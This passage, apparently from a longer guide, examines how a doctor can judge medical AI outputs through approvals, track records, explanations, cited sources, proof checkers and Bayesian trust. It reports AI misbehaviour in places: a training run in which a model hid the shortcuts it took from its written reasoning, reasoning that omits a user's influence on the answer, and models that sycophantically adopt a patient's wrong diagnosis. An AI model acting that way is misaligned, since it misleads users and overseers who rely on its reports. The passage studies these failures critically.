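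It seems reasonable for a doctor to rely on a regulator to judge the quality of the evidence, since the regulator can demand data that she will never see. But an approval applies to a particular product and use, and she still has to decide whether her patient falls within it. If a regulator has authorised her software for adults, the approval is little reason to believe its output about a child's mole.

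An approval can also mean less than it seems to. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports on a Nolla Health app that prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) temporarily relaxes certain state rules for the company, and specifies that this is not "an endorsement or approval" of its use of AI. A patient who saw the headline might wrongly think the state had vouched for the app. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, which gives the company a reason to be careful but isn't evidence that the prescriptions are right.

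A state can't waive federal requirements, so federal approval is a separate question. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) quotes the law professor Sara Gerke, who asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review it before the pilot began.

Documentation can be more useful than a stamp of approval, because it may show whether the evidence covers patients like the user's. A model card, for example, is a short document that reports how well a model performed in various conditions and groups, such as people with different skin types. Hatherley points out that developers often fail to revise these cards when they update a model, and that even a revised card may be too general to help with a particular decision. He also considers "update cards" that would list what had changed, but these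 would be impractical for a system that changes every other day and would give busy users more to read.

Some rules require companies to disclose this kind of information. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that may affect that accuracy. A US rule published in January 2024 required certified health-record software to let users look up similar details about the predictive models supplied with it. US law also allows medical device manufacturers to get certain updates authorised in advance, and FDA guidance recommends stating this on the label. Governments have been revising some of these requirements, so a user should check which ones currently apply to her software.

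A doctor also should not assume that her hospital has tested an AI tool on its own patients before adopting it. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without this testing.

### Utah's acne pilot

Another approach is to build up a track record where the system will be used, with close supervision at first. Nolla Health's pilot, which it announced in October 2026, works like this. Adults in Utah answer questions and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

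| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different review schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The pilot is due to end in October 2027.

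A record of this kind avoids some of the problems that Epic's model had, because it comes from the same app and the same population as the cases it will be used to support. The first 100 patients hardly need it, since two physicians have approved each prescription. Patients in the second and third stages receive prescriptions that no physician has seen, so they depend on the results from the earlier stages.

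Those stages provide limited evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of those 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be about 0.6%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for mild acne treatments, which the company chose partly because they are low-risk, but not for a drug that often causes serious harm.

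Physicians can also agree with the system when it is wrong. In the first stage, they review prescriptions the system has already written, and they may approve some they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases, but that figure has the same weakness and comes from the company itself.

As the review loosens, mistakes also become harder to find. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prescriptions in a month are inappropriate. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. The separate review of side effects would catch some of them, but perhaps not one given to a patient who has a different skin disease and doesn't get better. If the company updates the system after the first few hundred patients, those patients' results will be good evidence about the new version only if its outputs are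 mostly the same.

An earlier pilot in Utah, run by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians check the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the state's medical licensing board urged officials to shut the pilot down because it was concerned that the system would eventually authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the system must show consistent safety under full review before the next phase begins. That answers the board's concern only if the full review covers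 enough cases. Even 250 patients are few for 192 drugs, and some of the drugs may hardly appear in the review.

### What the user can check

A family doctor using software to assess a mole can start by comparing her patient and the mole with the people and lesions the software is meant for, which its instructions should describe. If the mole is under a fingernail or partly covered by a tattoo, and researchers didn't test the software on lesions like that, she has little reason to apply their results to it, however well the software does on ordinary moles.

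She should then compare the version number on her screen with the one in the study, and check when the researchers collected their data, which may have been years before publication. If the manufacturer can't tell her which version the researchers tested, she should treat the results as evidence about a related product.

The study should describe how the researchers chose the lesions, which ones they left out and how they decided the right answer for each. If they tested only suspicious lesions, as Miller and colleagues did, a doctor who photographs every mole is using the software on a different mix of lesions, and the results may be too low or too high for her. She should also be wary if the researchers took a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph as the right answer, because the study then measured agreement with dermatologists.

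The best evidence would come from the doctor's own records, provided she writes down her decision before she looks at the output. But if she sees five melanomas in a year and the software catches four, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. If 20 similar practices with the same software and cameras pooled a year's results, and the software caught 80 out of 100 melanomas, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

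Until she has such results, she can repeat her calculations with the best and worst figures from other places. The device that Miller and colleagues tested caught 97.1% of melanomas at best and 63.2% at worst. Suppose that 2% of the moles she photographs are melanomas and that the software labels 75% of the harmless ones "benign". After a "benign" output, the chance of melanoma would be about 1 in 1,300 with the best figure and about 1 in 100 with the worst. If she would refer a patient at 1 in 100 but not at 1 in 1,300, she doesn't yet know enough about the software to rely on a "benign" output alone.

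## Can an explanation or a direct check justify believing the output?

A track record gives the doctor averages, such as how often her software is right about patients like this one. An explanation or a direct check might give her a reason to believe or doubt this particular output.

Suppose the software returns "malignant, 80%" with a heat map highlighting the mole's left edge. The heat map shows which part of the photograph affected the score, but even an accurate account of how the software reached its output may not be evidence of melanoma. If the software instead displayed "irregular streaks at the left edge," that would be a claim about the mole, which the doctor could check through her dermatoscope. The streaks would be evidence of melanoma even if the software had never used them.

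Either kind of explanation helps her decide whether to believe the output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much it helps:

odds that the output is right, after a convincing explanation = odds before × [P(explanation looks convincing, if output is right) ÷ P(explanation looks convincing, if output is wrong)]

Suppose 80% of outputs are right. If the explanations look convincing for 95% of right outputs and 90% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the probability that an output is right only to about 81%. If they look convincing for just 30% of wrong outputs, a convincing explanation raises it to about 93%, and an unconvincing one lowers it to about 22%. These rates depend on who judges the explanation. A dermatologist might see that the "streaks" are hairs, while a family doctor might see streaks because they have just read about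 them in the explanation.

### Feature-importance explanations

Many explanations show how much each feature of the input, such as a word or a part of a photograph, contributed to the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a well-known method called LIME, which does this without looking inside the classifier. For a photograph of a mole, it would work like this:

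1. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the photograph and greys out a random selection of patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score for "malignant".
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
5. It highlights the patches with the largest weights.

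LIME chooses the simple model g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here f is the classifier, L measures how badly g reproduces the classifier's scores on the altered copies, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity.

LIME's result describes how the classifier behaves for photographs very similar to this one, and it can miss features that affect the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which LIME can't explain because no single patch is responsible for the tint. If a mole classifier reacted to a tint from the doctor's camera, LIME's highlights wouldn't reveal it.

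In one experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its outputs, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's highlights for the same photographs, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

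LIME might similarly expose a mole classifier that detects ink rings. But the students learned mostly about the classifier, not about which of its ten outputs were right. It had used the background for all ten, eight of which were right, so anyone who rejected outputs for that reason would have rejected mostly right answers. An explanation like this is a defeater for the track record, because it suggests the classifier will do worse where the backgrounds are different.

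### Do explanations help people judge single outputs?

Researchers test this by comparing people who see only a system's outputs with people who also see explanations. The comparison can easily mislead when the system is much more accurate than the participants, because anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no information.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this by choosing cases on which the system was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the LSAT, a short written argument. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system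 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the system's chosen answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the explanations seem to have been persuasive in both cases.

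*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons of this kind. On average, explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a harm of 0.59 to a benefit of 0.74. The average is a poor guide to whether any particular explanation will help.

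Later experiments also had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the predictions more often, whether the predictions were right or wrong, and didn't significantly change how accurate people were.

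Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Participants were right 37% of the time on their own, 50% after seeing the system's answer and 49% after seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only at the last stage, so the explanations made them more confident without making them more accurate.

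The evidence on moles is somewhat more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, first with a classifier's output and later with an explanation as well. The explanation named a recognised sign for telling melanomas from harmless moles and marked where it was. The average of the dermatologists' sensitivity and specificity rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. That gain amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse. They were also seeing the images for the second time, which may account for part of the gain.

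Reviews of medical studies disagree about how often explanations help. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. But one of the improvements it cites, from 82.5% to 88.5%, came from AI assistance that included explanations, so the output alone might have produced much of it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied whether people saw an explanation and found gains of two to four percentage points.

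### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such mixed results. It argues that an explanation helps a person and a system do better together than either alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose a system claims that there is a way through. To check this without help, the user would have to search the maze herself. But if the system draws a route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This works even if the system is usually wrong. A bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one, though. And to check a claim about which of three exits is nearest, she would need to see the shortest route to each.

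Whether a user can verify an output from its explanation depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia can confirm where Einstein was born, but a highlighted sentence of praise in a film review isn't enough to show that the reviewer liked the film, because the reviewer may take the praise back later.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judge that explanations allowed verification, the person and the system together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed that explanations had produced such a gain. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the results could have influenced their decisions.

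A second experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides a newer test. They gave LSAT questions to four groups of 20 people and chose the questions so that the system was right about six out of ten:

| Shown with the system's answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
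| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, so they must have looked different in the two cases. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since a reader can follow a verbal argument and notice a gap in it. But the expert explanations, which Cohen and colleagues took from an earlier study by Bansal and colleagues, helped much less on the same questions. So the way an explanation is written seems to matter, as well as the kind of task. The groups were small, and even with the best explanations people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

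The other results mostly fit too. Nothing in a student's profile can prove that she passed, so Marusich and colleagues' explanations gave people little to verify. The dermatologists could look for the sign the software named, but finding it doesn't settle the diagnosis.

An explanation that doesn't let people check the output might still become useful with experience. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies. When people saw explanations and learned the right answer after each case, they and the system together tended to do better than either alone. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the combination clearly did worse than the better of the two alone.

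A doctor who sees pathology reports might learn, for instance, that her software is often wrong when its heat map highlights the skin around a mole. But only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none compared people who got it with people who didn't. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment got feedback after each of 20 cases, and explanations still didn't help them.

### A language model's written reasoning

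A user can treat a chatbot's written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer or as an argument to check for herself.

Studies cited by Lack and colleagues found that an AI system's stated reasoning is an unreliable record of how it reached its answer. One way to test the reasoning is to change the question slightly. Suppose a chatbot gives the right dose for a drug, but gives a different dose when the user adds that her professor expects that one. If the reasoning for the second answer discusses only pharmacology, it leaves out the professor's expectation, and someone who saw only that answer would have no way of knowing that the expectation had changed it.

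Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall didn't mean that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

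This was a single training run, and it doesn't show how often the reasoning behind medical answers is misleading. But it shows that the absence of a suspicious step from the written reasoning is weak evidence that the model took none. An admission of such a step is much stronger evidence that the model took it. If the reasoning includes "I couldn't open the file, so I estimated the figure", the user has a good reason not to believe the figure.

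Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, whether the user can verify the answer with an explanation matters more than whether the explanation describes the model's real process. A proof is valid even if the mathematician guessed the result first. Similarly, if a chatbot's argument starts from facts the user can look up and each step follows, she can believe the conclusion however the model reached it. If the explanation is only that a mole's border "looks irregular", she has to examine the border herself.

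### Opening the cited source

Some chatbots cite sources, which give the user something to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system, and passages it cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

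For 192 of the questions, three physicians rated the passages and the majority view counted. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of questions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage supports the answer | 143 | 11 |
| No passage supports it | 25 | 13 |

The physicians found support for 85% of the right answers, but also for 46% of the wrong ones. So finding support multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only about 1.9, while finding none divides them by about 3.6. A failed check is a stronger reason to doubt an answer than a successful check is to believe it.

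The physicians seem to have given apparent support too much weight. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a passage supported it. These numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also have been more tempting for other reasons.

A genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer if it is out of date or concerns different patients. For example, a guideline that recommends a cream for adults is little reason to prescribe it for a child. The doctor therefore has to check whether the source exists, contains the claim, is trustworthy, and applies to her patient.

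People usually don't check the references a chatbot gives them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot tested. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, who should be more careful than most. Of the 75 who answered questions about using AI, 31 said they came across invented references often or very often, yet 13 said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them.

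People check more when checking is easy. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use a system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Two evidence documents were available in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates.

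However, people read less when they were given an explanation. Among participants who saw only the verdict and the system's certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. An explanation can therefore lead people to skip reading the documents, which is a better check.

### Recomputing and testing code

Users can check some outputs without relying on a source. If a chatbot calculates that a dose of 15 mg per kilogram comes to 270 mg for an 18 kg child, a doctor can confirm this with a calculator. She still has to look up whether 15 mg per kilogram is the right dose for that drug. Asking the same chatbot to repeat the calculation is a weaker check, because it may make the same mistake.

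Code is harder to check completely. Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot for a program that lists which patients are due for a skin examination. She can test it on patients whose dates she has already worked out. One wrong result proves the program has a fault, but correct results are only weak evidence about cases she hasn't tried. A program that fails for one patient in 1,000 would still pass 100 randomly chosen tests about 90% of the time.

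She will learn more from awkward cases, such as a patient who was born on 29 February or has never had an examination. She should choose some of these herself, because if the chatbot misunderstood what she meant by "due", the tests it writes may contain the same misunderstanding.

### What a proof checker establishes

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. How the proof was found doesn't affect whether the checker accepts it.

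In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Nobody could follow everything the agents did, but the computer check gives us a reason to believe the theorem without relying on their track record or on any explanation of how they worked.

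A mathematician still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original question, and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. If someone had copied the equations with a wrong sign or defined "smooth" too loosely, the checker could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. These checks are usually much less work than following the whole proof.

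The exact statement matters here because it includes the words "under a smooth outside force." Someone who wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force still had no answer in September. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, as Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

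A layperson can't compare the formal statement with the question, but she can ask whether mathematicians outside the company have done so. The theorem is about equations, so checking the proof can't show whether real water ever behaves like this, which is a question for physics.

### Predictions that nobody can check yet

A pathologist can usually settle within days whether a mole is malignant, but nobody can yet check a prediction that the patient will have another melanoma within five years. Fok and Weld make a similar point about predicting whether a criminal will reoffend, where chance and unknown circumstances limit what anyone can verify from an explanation.

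An explanation may still reveal a mistake in such a prediction. If it shows that the software used the wrong age for the patient, the doctor can correct the age and run the software again. If she finds no mistake, she still needs the software's track record and calibration to judge how likely the prediction is to come true.

Even waiting for the outcome may not settle whether the software was right. If it gives a patient a 30% chance of another melanoma and none appears, the forecast may have been good or bad, and only results for many patients could show which. Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check. If a doctor gives antibiotics because of a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the antibiotics may have prevented sepsis, or the alert may have been wrong.

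## What difference do the user's existing beliefs about the system make?

Two doctors can see the same output about the same mole and reasonably reach different conclusions, because they started with different beliefs about the mole and the software. The calculations with Bayes' rule in earlier sections assumed that the doctor knew how reliable her software was, but usually she isn't sure. So when an output surprises her, she has two beliefs to reconsider, since the mole may be more dangerous than it looked or the software may be less reliable than she thought.

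### Revising both beliefs at once

Suppose the doctor has examined a mole and gives it a 5% chance of being malignant. She is 70% sure that her classifier is sound, meaning that it is right about 90% of malignant lesions and 90% of harmless ones. Otherwise, she thinks, it is no better than a coin toss. The classifier returns "malignant". To see what she should now believe, imagine 10,000 situations that fit her beliefs:

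| | Situations | Malignant and flagged | Harmless and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier is sound | 7,000 | 315 | 665 |
| Classifier is a coin toss | 3,000 | 75 | 1,425 |

The classifier flags the mole in 2,480 of these situations. It is sound in 980 of those, so her confidence that it is sound should fall from 70% to about 40%. The mole is malignant in 390 of the 2,480, so the chance of malignancy should rise from 5% to about 16%. If she had been certain that the classifier was sound, only the first row would matter, and the chance would have risen to about 32%.

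Her confidence falls because a sound classifier would flag only 14% of moles like this one, while a coin toss would flag half of them. A "benign" output would have raised her confidence to about 80%. It would have done so even if the program returned "benign" for every photograph, because she hasn't considered that kind of failure.

Her beliefs about how a bad classifier behaves therefore make a large difference. If she believed that a bad one would flag only 5% of moles, at random, a "malignant" output would raise her confidence in the classifier to about 87% and her estimate of the chance of malignancy to about 29%.

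The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model of this kind in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with a later one by Erik Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. Let h be the probability that the claim is true, r the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. After the source makes the claim:

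new probability of the claim = h[r + (1 − r)a] ÷ {h[r + (1 − r)a] + (1 − h)(1 − r)a}

new probability that the source is reliable = hr ÷ [hr + (1 − r)a]

With the doctor's figures and a set to 50%, the chance of malignancy rises to about 23% and her confidence in the classifier falls to about 19%. Her confidence falls further than in the first calculation because a reliable source in this model never raises a false alarm. In general, a claim makes the source look more reliable if h is greater than a, and less reliable if h is smaller.

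Olsson's model allows for more kinds of source, and the user spreads her belief over every possible level of reliability, from a source that is always right, through one that answers at random, to one that is always wrong. Suppose the doctor's average estimate of the classifier's reliability starts at two thirds, as in the simulations by Merdes and colleagues. If the classifier outputs "malignant" for a mole with a 5% chance of being malignant, she raises that chance to about 10% and lowers her average estimate of reliability to 52%. A second "malignant" output for a similar mole would lower the average to 42%. She would then think the classifier is wrong more often than right, so a third "malignant" output, for another such mole, would lower her estimate of that mole's chance of being malignant from 5% to about 4%.

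### When surprising outputs only lower trust

Trusting a source less after it makes an implausible claim is often sensible, and people do this without prompting. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants claims from either a nurse or a drug addict, such as "one of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium". Participants judged sources less reliable after unexpected claims, and claims from more reliable sources changed their beliefs more. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model in an experiment on how people revise their trust.

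A user with wrong expectations may come to distrust a sound system. Suppose two doctors use the same sound classifier on 100 moles each, and 30 of each doctor's moles are malignant. The classifier flags 34 of each doctor's 100, including 27 of the malignant ones. Neither doctor learns the true diagnoses, and both start out 70% sure that the classifier is sound. The first doctor correctly believes that about 30% of such moles are malignant, so by Bayes' rule she should end up more than 99% sure that the classifier is sound. The second believes that only 5% are malignant, so she should end up less than 1% sure.

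The second doctor needs the classifier more, because she underestimates how many of her patients have cancer. But the more cancers it finds, the less she believes it. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but she starts from an estimate of 5% that is too low. The outputs can't correct that estimate because she takes each surprising one mainly as evidence against the classifier.

Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations. Each simulated user received ten reports about one claim from the same source and, after each report, revised both their belief in the claim and their trust in the source. These users ended up about as accurate as others who never changed their initial trust. When the source was systematically wrong, users who began with mild trust and no knowledge of the base rate failed to discover it, because the false reports agreed with each other. Giving users the correct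 base rate improved their estimates of the source's reliability but improved their accuracy about the claim comparatively little. At very high or low base rates, these users virtually ignored the reports.

When several reports concern the same claim, revising both beliefs after each report can make the final belief depend on the order in which the reports arrive, which is hard to defend as rational. If the doctor photographs one mole three times, she should go back to her original beliefs and weigh the three outputs together. Even then, she can't learn from the outputs how reliable the software is unless she has some other way of finding out about the mole.

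### Evidence that breaks the circle

The second doctor needs evidence about the classifier that doesn't depend on her opinion of the moles. Merdes and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by known outcomes and judging it by one's own expectations, and a pathologist's report provides a known outcome. In the original example, the doctor's confidence in the classifier fell to about 40% when it flagged a mole she thought was harmless. Her confidence should then rise to about 81% if a biopsy shows melanoma, or fall to about 32% if the mole is harmless.

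She can also test the classifier on other moles, such as ten stored photographs with confirmed diagnoses. If it is right about nine, her confidence that it is sound should rise from 40% to about 96%, whatever she would have guessed about those ten moles. The chance that the disputed mole is malignant then rises from 16% to about 31%. If the classifier is right about only five, her confidence in it should fall below 1%. The ten photographs should include several melanomas, since otherwise a program that always returned "benign" would do well.

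A published test can serve the same purpose if it is independent and applies to her patients, and so can a dermatologist who examines the disputed mole without seeing the output. If the dermatologist also suspects melanoma, the doctor has more reason to believe both that the mole is malignant and that the classifier is sound. Running the same software again on the same photograph gives her no such evidence.

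Her starting figure of 70% also needs support. It is reasonable if she chose it after reading a careful validation study, but if it comes from a general dislike of computers, her conclusion will reflect that prejudice even when she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

### How people come to trust or distrust a system

Some early experiments found that people trusted algorithms too little, while others found that people trusted them a good deal. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion" after asking participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, for example about how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person. Seeing a model make mistakes is a good reason to trust it less, but not to prefer a person who makes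 more mistakes.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation". Their participants made estimates, such as a person's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. They followed the same advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This is compatible with the finding that people trust an algorithm less after seeing it fail, because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail.

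A user can also trust a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Schmidt and Blatt cite Steyvers and Kumar, who attribute both automation bias and algorithm aversion to users' incomplete or distorted ideas about the system.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

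| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the system's suggestion was wrong. Some of their trust was reasonable, because a system that is wrong 30% of the time would get its first ten cases right only about 3% of the time. Anyone who noticed the perfect start therefore had evidence that the system was good. But each radiologist could also see the mammogram, and many gave more weight to the suggestion. Because Dratsch and colleagues chose the system's errors, the figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

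*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The same review reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Some extra deference makes sense for trainees and non-specialists, since someone with a weak opinion should usually give more weight to a good source, but it leaves them with little protection when the source is wrong.

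Randomised studies of language models have found both underuse and overuse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a model. Those with access scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access evidently didn't benefit from much of what the model could have told them, though we can't tell from the scores whether they disbelieved its answers or asked it the wrong questions.

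*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a more recent randomised study, reports a sign of overreliance among physicians who received AI suggestions while talking to simulated patients. It also mentions recent work suggesting that language models are more helpful to physicians who have been trained to use AI. Training might have this effect by giving physicians more accurate beliefs about when the models are right.

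A trial with real patients is more reassuring about automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes written by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by physicians who didn't. An analysis could distinguish the two sets of notes little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. So the chatbot doesn't seem to have changed physicians' decisions systematically. They could still have followed a few bad suggestions, which this kind of comparison might not detect.

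### When the output follows the user's opinion

A chatbot user's beliefs can also change the output, because a sycophantic model moves its answers towards what she already believes or wants to hear. A skin classifier that receives only a photograph can't do this, because the doctor's opinion isn't part of its input.

An answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion is weak evidence for that opinion, because the system might well have given the same answer even if the opinion were wrong. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a rash is harmless. When she asks a neutral question, the chatbot answers "harmless" for 90% of harmless rashes and 20% of serious ones, so that answer should raise her confidence to about 95%. When she mentions her opinion first, the chatbot answers "harmless" for 97% of harmless rashes and 60% of serious ones, so the same answer should raise her confidence to only about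 87%.

Disagreement, however, becomes stronger evidence. If the chatbot answers "serious" to the neutral question, the chance that the rash is serious rises from 20% to about 67%. If it gives that answer after she says she thinks the rash is harmless, the chance rises to about 77%.

A chatbot can be right to move towards the user's view. A doctor who has felt a mole knows something that the chatbot doesn't, so her opinion is evidence about the mole. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes sycophancy about facts as moving further towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. It also warns that training a model to resist users' opinions may make it less responsive to useful information, because the two behaviours depend on partly overlapping components. Even if the chatbot gave the doctor's opinion the right weight, its answer would partly repeat her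 judgement, and she would count that judgement twice if she treated the chatbot's agreement as fully independent.

### How often models follow the user

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 medical cases. Each model first listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another language model, playing the patient, then insisted on a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any symptoms. On average, the models ended up ranking the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was close to the correct one.

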